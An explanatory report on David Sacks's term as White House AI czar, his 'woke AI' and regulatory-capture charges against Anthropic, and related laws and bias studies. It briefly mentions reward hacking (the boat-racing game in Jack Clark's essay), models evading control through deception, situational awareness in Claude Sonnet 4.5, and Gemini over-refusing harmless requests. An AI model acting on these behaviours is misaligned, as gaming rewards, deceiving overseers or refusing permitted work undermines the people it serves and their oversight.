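# David Sacks's critique of "woke AI" and AI safety

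## David Sacks, his White House post and the policies he opposed

David Sacks, a technology investor and podcast host, advised President Donald Trump on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026. His title was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, but almost everyone, including Trump, called him a "czar". Sacks makes two charges against people who want to regulate AI. The first is that rules meant to make AI fair or safe give it a political slant. Critics call the result "woke AI", meaning AI whose answers lean toward progressive views on race, sex and related subjects. Sacks prefers the term "Orwellian AI", by which he means AI that lies, distorts answers or rewrites history to serve those in power. His second charge is that Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models and has argued for AI safety laws, uses fear of AI to obtain rules that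 favor it. That would be regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it governs, often by burdening their smaller rivals.

Sacks came to the United States from South Africa as a child, studied economics at Stanford and law at the University of Chicago, and in 1999 joined the startup that became PayPal, where he rose to chief operating officer. He later founded Yammer, a social network for use inside companies, which Microsoft bought in 2012 for $1.2 billion. In 2017 he co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. Much of his public following comes from *All-In*, a podcast on technology, business and politics that he hosts with three other investors. His complaint about biased institutions predates his interest in AI. In their 1995 book *The Diversity Myth*, he and Peter Thiel, who also studied at Stanford and later worked with him at PayPal, attacked political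 correctness at Stanford and argued that the university's multiculturalism had made it intolerant of dissent. He now makes a similar argument about AI companies.

### The post and its powers

Trump announced Sacks's appointment on December 5, 2024, a month after the election. In *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump*, Trump (2024) wrote that Sacks would guide policy on AI and cryptocurrency, work on a legal framework for the crypto industry, safeguard free speech online and "steer us away from Big Tech bias and censorship".

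The position was new, Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024), and needed no Senate confirmation. Sacks held it as a special government employee, a category for outside experts hired for temporary or intermittent work. According to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of Sacks, such employees may serve up to 130 days within one year and face looser ethics rules than full-time officials. He stayed at Craft Ventures throughout, which led to a dispute over conflicts of interest.

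Whether Sacks stayed within the 130-day limit was disputed. In a September 2025 letter to him, Senator Warren's office (2025) calculated that he would have reached it on May 29, 2025 if he had worked every calendar day since the inauguration, or on July 25 if he had worked every business day. Craft Ventures said that he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House said that it counted only the days he worked as czar. Nobody had published that count, so the letter's dates don't establish whether Sacks had reached the limit.

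Reports of Sacks's departure as AI and crypto czar briefly conflicted. On March 25, 2026, the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) named the first members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, with Sacks as co-chair. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* cited a senior White House adviser who said Sacks would keep his czar duties. The next day, Sacks told Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee had ended, and Reuters reported that he was stepping down. An administration official confirmed this to Mitchell (2026) for *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, adding that Sacks's 130 days of service had not been consecutive. The Fox report seems to have been out of date within a day. The title stayed vacant until October, when Trump gave it to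 Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

Sacks remains co-chair of the council, alongside Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. The council brings together experts from industry and universities. It makes recommendations but cannot issue rules.

The best evidence of how much Sacks could decide as czar is Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on January 23, 2025 and the Federal Register (2025) published a week later. It gave the Special Advisor, Sacks's post, two tasks, both shared with the president's science adviser and national security adviser. The three were to write an action plan for AI within 180 days. They were also to review everything that agencies had done under the Biden administration's AI order and identify whatever stood in the way of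 the new policy. Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as existing law allowed. The director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the agencies, was to rewrite two memoranda on the government's own use of AI in coordination with the science adviser, and the clause assigning that work doesn't mention Sacks's post.

Formally, Sacks could draft, flag and recommend policies. He could not repeal a regulation, open an enforcement case or sign an order, and he had no vote in Congress. An adviser the president listens to may have far more influence than these formal powers suggest, but someone else signed the policies for which people credit or blame Sacks.

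### The two strands of Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which Sacks would later help dismantle, on October 30, 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch, and it can impose duties on private companies only where Congress has already given the president that power. Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, and most of it assigns tasks to government departments. The first of its eight principles is that AI must be safe and secure, and the fourth is that AI policy must advance equity and civil rights. The provisions that followed from the first principle applied to different people than those that followed from the fourth.

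The order's safety provisions are mainly in section 4.2. They targeted frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which are usually trained with very large amounts of computing power. The order's term is "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers set during training. It also had to be good, or easy to make good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block such uses.

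Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing such a model, or showing an intent to. The company had to report:

- its training activities, current and planned, and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters), and how it secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

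Until the Commerce Department wrote a technical definition, the order applied the duty to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Biden signed, at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the general threshold. The rule was aimed at the next generation of models and the few companies that could afford to build one.

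Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could theoretically reach 10^20 operations per second for training AI. At that speed, a cluster would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because no cluster sustains its theoretical maximum.

These duties did bind private developers. Their legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that gives the president certain powers over industry for national defense. Section 4.2 required disclosure but created no license or approval step before release. A company whose model did badly on a red-team test had to report the result, but the section did not require it to hold the model back. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports, but it had not issued a final version when Biden left office.

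The order's civil rights provisions mainly concern algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful or unjustified differences in how an automated system treats people of different protected groups. For example, a tenant-screening program might wrongly turn away applicants of one race more often than others. Section 7 of the Federal Register text directed the Justice Department to convene the heads of the federal civil rights offices and to report on AI in sentencing, parole and policing. It directed the Labor Department to publish guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring, and the housing department to explain how existing fair housing law applies to tenant screening and online advertising. It only "encouraged" two financial regulators to consider requiring the firms they supervise to check lending models for bias.

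Section 10.1 required OMB to set minimum practices for any federal use of AI that affected people's rights or safety, including "assessing and mitigating disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination". Disparate impact is a rule's unequal effect on different groups, whether or not anyone intended it. OMB also had to advise agencies on applying these practices to AI they bought.

These provisions could affect private companies indirectly. A vendor selling to an agency would face the agency's new standards, and landlords and banks remained subject to existing discrimination laws. But section 7 placed no new duty on companies for building chatbots, and it did not prescribe how a model should answer a question. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the order as applying primarily to the government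 rather than the private sector. That is fair for the order as a whole, though section 4.2 is a major exception.

The strands overlap in two places relevant to the origins of Sacks's complaint. First, the order's definition of red-teaming gives "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as an example of the flaws that testers look for. Companies had to report red-team results according to guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write, and that guidance could in principle have asked for tests of discriminatory output. The interim list, in force until the guidance arrived, covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication, but not discriminatory output. Second, under section 10.1, OMB was to recommend safeguards to agencies against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive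 outputs" from generative AI. This section does concern chatbot output, but only through recommendations to agencies.

### Revocation, replacement and the fight over state laws

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked 78 Biden-era actions at once, listing the AI order between one on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening section condemns diversity, equity and inclusion programs, border policy and "climate extremism", but does not mention AI. The document gives no separate reason for revoking the AI order's safety reporting provisions or its civil rights provisions.

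Revoking an order does not by itself undo what agencies have done under it, so three days later Executive Order 14179 assigned Sacks and two colleagues to review those actions. The order also stated a new aim, declaring that the United States must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" to keep its lead. The Federal Register text defines "artificial intelligence" but not "ideological bias", and it sets no test for finding such bias. In Biden's order, "bias" usually appears next to "discrimination" and refers to unfair treatment of people, for instance by a lending model, whereas in Trump's it refers to the political leaning of the system itself. A model could have one kind of bias without the other. The action plan followed in July 2025, together with an order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing.

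With the federal rules gone, attention moved to the states, several of which had passed or were drafting AI laws. Congress can override state law with federal law, a power called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models and automated decision systems for ten years. Sacks supported the idea. The proposal was unusual because it would have suspended state rules without replacing them with a federal standard. Senators rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money, partly to satisfy the rules on what a budget bill may contain. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

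The administration then took another route. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called on Congress to pass a single national standard. An executive order cannot cancel a state law on its own. As of October 2026, Congress had still not passed a law broadly regulating the use or development of AI, NPR reported, while California and other states had enacted their own measures.

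## The claim that AI rules produce biased, "Orwellian" AI

Sacks's main example of a harmful state law was one that Colorado's legislature passed in May 2024 to make companies guard against algorithmic discrimination. He attacked it on the *All-In* episode of October 3, 2025, and made a fuller case a month later on the podcast of the venture capital firm a16z (*David Sacks*, 2025).

Sacks's argument begins with liability, according to a machine transcript in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026). A bank or employer that discriminates already breaks the law, whatever tools it uses. Sacks objected that Colorado, Illinois and California were also targeting the company that made the tool. He said that company can't foresee every use of its model and could be liable even when an answer is "100% true and accurate".

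Sacks predicted that developers would build a "DEI layer" (for diversity, equity and inclusion) into their models, because he could see no other way to comply. The layer would withhold or distort answers that might have a disparate impact. In the *All-In* episode transcribed as Speak AI's *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*, he gave the example of a mortgage officer who looks only at race-neutral facts such as credit ratings. If the officer's decisions still fell unevenly across groups, he said, the developer could be in trouble for a truthful model. All-In Predictions (2025), an unofficial log of the hosts' forecasts, has him predicting "the return of woke AI at the state level".

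Sacks told the a16z hosts that the term "woke AI" "somehow trivializes" the problem. DeSoto's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'* also reported the remark. The term suggests an annoying chatbot, while Sacks had in mind something closer to George Orwell's *1984*, in which clerks rewrite old newspapers to match the ruling party's current line. He expects AI to become the main way people get information, which would let whoever controls its answers control what people know. He also fears that an AI assistant that knows everything about its user would be the "perfect tool for the government to monitor and control you".

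He worries much less about machines turning on people, as in *The Terminator*, because he thinks AI has no objectives of its own and does what users tell it to do. In The Hugh Hewitt Show's *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI* (2025), he placed such fears "pretty much in the realm of science fiction". But a government could misuse obedient AI while another system escaped its developer's control, and evidence for one risk is not evidence against the other. The surveillance danger would also exist even if no state had ever passed a discrimination law.

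### Gemini's false history

Sacks cites a real and embarrassing failure as evidence that AI had already started rewriting history. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini found that it drew America's Founding Fathers, popes and Nazi-era German soldiers as people of various races. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on February 22. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

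Sacks told the a16z hosts that these outputs were "not an accident". He's right that they came from deliberate tuning, although Google did not intend the historical errors. The case shows that a developer's attempt to promote diversity can make a model misrepresent the past.

Gemini's failure doesn't show that regulation was responsible. Sacks blamed Biden's Executive Order 14110, which he said had "something like 20 pages of DEI language", but he named no provision that would have required Google to build Gemini that way, and the order placed no requirements on companies about how chatbots depict people. The budget office issued its guidance to agencies under the order in late March 2024, after Gemini's failure, and Colorado's law followed in May. Google gave a commercial explanation, saying that it has users all over the world and wanted the feature to work for all of them. Perhaps the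 political climate in Washington also influenced the company, but Sacks gave no evidence of that.

A company can also distort its model without any interest in DEI. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. No regulator was involved in this case either, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's question.

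### What Colorado's law covered

Colorado's law is a better test of Sacks's argument because it did put duties on developers. A case of disparate impact illustrates how those duties might have affected a model.

Suppose an employer uses a program to screen job applicants, and it selects 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.3, so the ratio of the second to the first is 0.6. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The program would have had to select 40 people from the second group to reach 0.8.

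A ratio of 0.6 does not prove that the employer broke the law. Under federal employment law, the employer can defend the program by showing that it measures something related to the job and necessary to the business. The applicants can still win if they show that a method with less unequal results would have served the employer as well.

A worried developer might find that the program marks people down for gaps in their work history. If the gaps don't predict performance, removing the penalty could raise the second group's number without making the program any less accurate. If they do, removing it makes the program somewhat less accurate, and here Sacks has a point. A lending model could estimate everyone's risk of default correctly and still produce a ratio of 0.6, and a developer afraid of lawsuits might make it less accurate to raise the ratio. But the developer would be changing a score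 or a ranking, and would have no reason to change what the model tells a student about George Washington.

The text of the law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), supports some of what Sacks said about it. It covered unequal impact as well as unequal treatment, it applied to developers, and its list of protected traits included limited proficiency in English. Sacks guessed from this last item that a model that "says something bad about illegal aliens" would violate the law. That is a misreading. The law defined algorithmic discrimination as an "unlawful differential treatment or impact", and a developer's duty to guard against it applied only to "high-risk" systems. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a decision about:

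- education or employment;
- lending or other financial services;
- housing or insurance;
- health care, legal services or essential government services.

A chatbot's rude remark about immigrants does not determine whether anyone gets a loan. The law also required developers to take only "reasonable care", and only against known or reasonably foreseeable risks arising from the system's "intended and contracted uses". A developer that followed the law's documentation rules would have been presumed to have taken such care.

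The boundary was less clear when someone used a general chatbot for one of these decisions. If a loan officer pasted an application into a chatbot and relied on its advice, the advice could count as a substantial factor, and the lender would then have had duties under the law. The chatbot's developer would have had a good argument that it never intended or contracted for that use, unless it had sold the product to lenders.

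One clause gives Sacks some support because it appears to reward restricting speech. The law excluded chatbots that provide information from the high-risk category if they had a use policy prohibiting content that is "discriminatory or harmful", and it defined neither term for this purpose. A cautious company might have adopted such a policy to be safe, but the clause changed little. A chatbot that played no substantial part in a listed decision was not high-risk anyway, and one that did play such a part lost the exclusion even if it had the policy. In the other two states Sacks named, Illinois's 2024 law on AI discrimination and California's 2025 civil rights regulations on automated decisions both concern employment.

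The administration nonetheless took up his argument. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump warned that Colorado's law might force models to produce false results. Sacks told Hewitt he would meet with a Justice Department task force to pick the "most egregious" state laws, and that the best arguments against them would rest on free speech and interstate commerce. xAI sued Colorado over the law on April 9, 2026. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, a month after Sacks left his post. It was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

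The department relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, not the provisions Sacks had mentioned. It argued that Colorado pushed companies to consider race and sex to avoid unintended disparities, while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity (Justice Department, 2026). The law did exempt systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Whether that is constitutional is a serious legal question. The department also said that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results", but its announcement gave no example.

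Colorado repealed the law before the court could rule on it. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, about six weeks before the 2024 act was due to take effect. Morrison Foerster (2026) noted that the original act will therefore never take effect. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). From January 1, 2027, it requires businesses to tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, and to explain the decision if it goes against them. Those people can then ask for a human review. The law's exclusions include language systems that people use only to get information, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Existing discrimination laws still apply.

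Davis Wright Tremaine attributes the repeal to complaints about complexity and cost, industry pressure, and xAI's lawsuit. Some developers may have begun preparing for the 2024 law, but none ever had to alter a model to comply with it, so Sacks's prediction about its effect on chatbots was never tested.

### Measurements of political slant

Chatbots lean left on most measurements. One of the largest is *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), which the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall produced without backing from an AI company. They collected answers from 24 models to 30 political questions and had 10,007 Americans rate the answers, yielding 180,126 assessments. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral, respondents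 found the answers less slanted.

This method measures what readers perceive, so an accurate answer can seem slanted if the facts favor one party, and a misleading one can seem balanced. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), by David Rozado for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, instead compared the models' wording with that of Democratic and Republican members of Congress, and examined their policy recommendations, their attitudes toward politicians and their answers to political orientation tests. Most of the chatbots again came out left of center.

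Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports more favorable results, partly because it measures something different. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair requested the same kind of help from opposite political sides, and a grader checked whether the model was equally thorough and willing both times. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The main grader was a Claude model, which is a reason for caution, although Anthropic's models did not rank first. A model could also score well on this test and still lean left when a user asks an open question. Newer models have since replaced the ones in all three studies.

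Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already defended Claude in an October 21, 2025 statement, after Sacks accused the company of trying to bring in woke AI through state laws. Amodei said the claim that Anthropic's models are unusually biased was unfounded. He cited the survey by Westwood and colleagues and Rozado's report, which he said had found Claude less biased than most major competitors. He conceded that no company's model is balanced in every reply, and said that developers don't fully control what their models learn from training data. His evidence supports the claim that Claude was not an outlier, but it doesn't show that Claude was neutral, since the Westwood survey found a left slant in almost every model.

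None of these studies tests whether regulation caused the slant. Researchers could test this by comparing a model before and after a law took effect, or by comparing versions of it made for places with different laws. The timing is a problem for Sacks's explanation. In *The political ideology of conversational AI* (2023), Jochen Hartmann, Jasper Schwenzow and Maximilian Witte put 630 political statements to ChatGPT and found a left-libertarian, pro-environmental orientation. The paper came out in January 2023, nine months before Biden's order and more than a year before Colorado's law.

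A more likely source is the training that turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chatbot. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and on human ratings. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots and found that most leaned left, while a handful of base models scored near the center on average. The base models often answered incoherently, so their scores are weak evidence. Still, the pattern suggests that much of the slant comes from the later training, when companies make choices about tone, safety and fairness. Sacks may be right that developers add a political layer, even if no law requires it.

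### The order against "woke AI"

The administration responded to slanted models by using the government's power as a customer. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Sacks was involved in the drafting. He wrote on X that when colleagues asked him how to define "woke", he told them to call the conservative activist Christopher Rufo, and Rufo confirmed that he had helped. The order gives Sacks's post no part in carrying it out and assigns that job to the Office of Management and Budget, in consultation with three other officials.

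The order tells agencies to buy only large language models, the technology behind chatbots, that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. The order describes Gemini's historical images without naming Google, and mentions another model that put avoiding misgendering above preventing a nuclear apocalypse.

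Russell Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* on December 11, 2025. In the memo, known as M-26-04, he told agencies to write the two principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. The memo sets no minimum score for models. Agencies must ask a vendor for its use policy, a summary of the model and its testing, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They may ask for more, such as the results of political bias tests. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

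One optional question bears directly on Sacks's argument. An agency may ask what changes a developer made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one. The answers could show whether state laws had altered a model.

Critics saw the order as an example of what Sacks had warned about, people in power deciding what AI may say. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to major AI companies in July 2025 urging them to resist it, arguing that the administration was using state power to push its own political views. Critics can also point to the order's wording, which calls DEI "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that a model should not incorporate. Social scientists study these contested ideas, and an official who dislikes them is not an impartial judge of whether a model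 is neutral.

The administration replies that a buyer may choose what it buys. The order covers only federal purchases and says that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" private AI. Unlike under a law such as Colorado's, a company can turn down federal contracts and sell whatever it likes to everyone else. But the objection still applies, because developers usually sell versions of the same model to both the government and the public, and a vendor that loses a contract for breaking the principles may have to pay the cost of removing its product. A company that wants federal business therefore has a reason to adjust the model everyone uses, which is the same kind of indirect pressure that Sacks complained of in Colorado.

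So far the pressure looks mild. A developer can satisfy much of the neutrality principle by disclosing its instructions to the model, and an agency can end a contract for default only if the vendor refuses to fix a problem. Vought's memo restates the principle without the order's phrase "such as DEI". Writing in Lawfare, Merve Hickok (2026) criticized the memo as too weak because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and hardly examines existing contracts. The greater danger is how much the rules leave to officials' judgment. Because there is no agreed test of neutrality, an administration that wanted to punish a company for its politics could call the company's model biased, and the company would have no score to cite in its defense.

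## The charge that Anthropic uses fear to capture regulation

Sacks's second charge, that Anthropic frightens people to get rules that suit it, drew wide attention when he made it in response to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. Clark published the essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, on October 13, 2025. It was the text of a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley, California.

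Clark begins with a childhood memory of seeing shapes in his dark bedroom that he took for creatures. When he turned on the light, he found a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he argues, people turn on the light and find a "real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He adds that some people are spending huge sums to persuade the public that the creature is only a pile of clothes.

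One reason Clark gives for his fear is that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before, showed more signs of situational awareness than earlier models. It sometimes acted as though it knew it was an AI system. Clark is afraid of behavior that nobody can fully explain or predict, and he says his argument doesn't depend on whether any model is conscious.

His next reason comes from 2016, when he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, both worked at OpenAI. They wrote about a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game by collecting points. Instead of finishing the race, the boat circled in the middle of the course, hitting the same high-score barrel, crashing into walls and catching fire. Its designers wanted it to finish but had rewarded it for points. Clark thinks developers face the same problem when they train a chatbot on a score that only roughly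 tracks helpfulness. The boat illustrates well how a goal can go wrong, but a toy game can't show how often that happens in a commercial chatbot or how much harm it does.

Finally, AI had begun to help build its successors by writing parts of the software that labs use to train new models. Clark said that AI was not yet improving itself, but that he couldn't rule out a future system having its own wishes about how its successor should turn out.

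Clark asks for fairly little. He wants the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor their products' effects on mental health and children, and publish details about misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what people want. He doesn't call for licenses, a pause, or restrictions on model size or open-weight models, and he doesn't name a bill.

One line does fit Sacks's reading. Clark expects AI to become a matter of mass politics and writes that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". He later adds that a crisis will surely come and that people should have policy ideas ready for it. A suspicious reader could read this as a plan to alarm the public now and ask for much more later. Clark says he plans to ask people what worries them and build policy from the answers, but he never says what the "more ambitious things" might be.

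### The exchange in October 2025

Sacks replied on X the next day. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He also accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy".

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects and had supported a California safety bill, SB 53, only because Congress had not acted. He compared the bill's disclosure rules to labels on food and medicine, and said he wanted to avoid the "reactive, restrictive" regulation that had hit the nuclear industry. In making the nuclear comparison, he implicitly conceded some commercial interest, since light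 rules now might spare AI companies heavy ones later.

On October 20 Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman disclosed that his venture capital firm, Greylock, has invested in the company. Sacks called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". He then combined his two charges in one post, quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, writing that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states such as California.

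Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, responded on October 21 without naming Sacks. He defended Claude against the charge of bias and said that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard and had opposed only one provision of Trump's budget bill, the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. He also said that harming startups would make no sense, because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. That answers only part of the charge, because a company could welcome startups that buy its model while trying to keep out those that train their own frontier models.

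Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic. Nolan reported that Sacks pointed to the White House's recent approval of Claude for government use and accused the company of presenting itself as Trump's foe. Sacks was still accusing Anthropic of using fear to capture regulation in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

### Sacks's strongest evidence

Anthropic has tried to shape regulation. On September 8, 2025, it became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, KQED reported. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) said that the bill would "formalize practices" it already followed, and asked that later rules require companies to give more detail about their tests and let regulators update the requirements. It also warned that the bill's computing threshold might miss some powerful models. Sacks could fairly reply that Anthropic was asking the state to make Anthropic's own practices compulsory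 for other companies, and then to extend them.

Anthropic's political spending has also grown quickly. It spent $910,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*, and $1.97 million in the same quarter of 2026, according to Issue One, a group that tracks money in politics. That quarter, OpenAI spent $1.2 million, Microsoft about $3 million and Meta nearly $6 million. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lobbying covered subjects including AI safety standards and export controls. Export controls on chips may help Anthropic more than any state law, because they hold back its Chinese competitors. In February 2026 the company announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a political group that favors AI regulation.

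The Revolving Door Project's list of Anthropic hires includes Tarun Chhabra, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee, all formerly of Biden's National Security Council, and Joel Meyer, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security. Varnham O'Regan writes in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that these hires had "aggravated" Trump officials working on AI.

On March 1, 2026, Sacks wrote in a post that the Biden AI staffers had gone to work for Anthropic. He was responding to a video of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who recalled Biden officials predicting that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government". MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media watchdog, reported the post approvingly. Sacks didn't name the staffers, and the post doesn't show that anyone Anthropic hired had attended the meetings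 Andreessen described.

Amodei answered that every major AI company hires from both parties. Anthropic later added a policy official from Trump's first term to its board, and it uses lobbying firms tied to each party, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*. Balanced hiring is evidence against partisanship, but not much evidence against regulatory capture, since a company seeking favorable rules would want allies in both parties.

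Given the charge of regulatory capture, Anthropic's most awkward hire was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who became its first chief global affairs officer in August 2026. Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had helped lead the expert group whose June 2025 report informed SB 53 (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). He joined the trust that oversees Anthropic's public mission in January 2026, four months after the bill became law. Economists who study capture worry about this pattern because officials may go easy on, or do favors for, companies that might later employ them. No public evidence shows that Cuéllar expected a job when he worked on the report, and he was one of three leaders of the group.

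### How capture works, and what SB 53 requires

A rule can help a large company even while costing it money. Suppose compliance costs every firm $1 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a firm that brings in $5 million, perhaps enough to close it, but only 0.02% for a firm that brings in $5 billion. The large firm might be willing to pay that much to lose a competitor.

SB 53 would not have this effect on the $5 million firm, because the law exempts nearly all firms of that size. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bases a developer's duties on the computing power used to train its model and on the previous year's revenue of the developer and its affiliates.

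| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Has trained no model with more than 10^26 operations | None of the reporting duties |
| Has trained such a model, revenue of $500 million or less | Publish a short report with each new frontier model; report serious safety incidents to the state |
| Has trained such a model, revenue above $500 million | All of the above, plus publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use |

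A model above the computing threshold costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to the bill's author. A firm with $5 million in revenue could afford one only with a lot of outside investment. Even then, its short report would cover such things as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A startup that adapts someone else's open-weight model appears to be exempt too, because the bill defines a developer by the computing power the firm itself has used or intends to use.

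Amodei overstated the exemption slightly when he said that the law applies only to the very largest companies, since a well-funded lab with few sales must still produce the short report and report incidents. The capture charge also has some basis among companies above the revenue threshold, because the full duties would take a larger share of revenue from the smaller ones. If those duties cost $1 million, a developer just over the threshold would pay 0.2% of its revenue, ten times the proportion that a firm with $5 billion in revenue would pay, though few companies would give up on frontier AI over that cost.

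The bill also became less strict as it went through the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. Amodei said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption for smaller companies, which a firm trying to crush startups would have opposed.

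Sacks's argument would be stronger if it were about Anthropic's large rivals. If Anthropic already publishes its safety plans and a competitor doesn't, a law requiring publication burdens the competitor more. Anthropic has described the same effect more favorably, saying that without a law, labs might cut back on safety work to keep up with one another. Yet its rivals didn't react as if the law would hurt them. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's global affairs chief said the company was "pleased" with the law and that Meta called it a step in the right direction, though it advised skepticism about OpenAI's praise.

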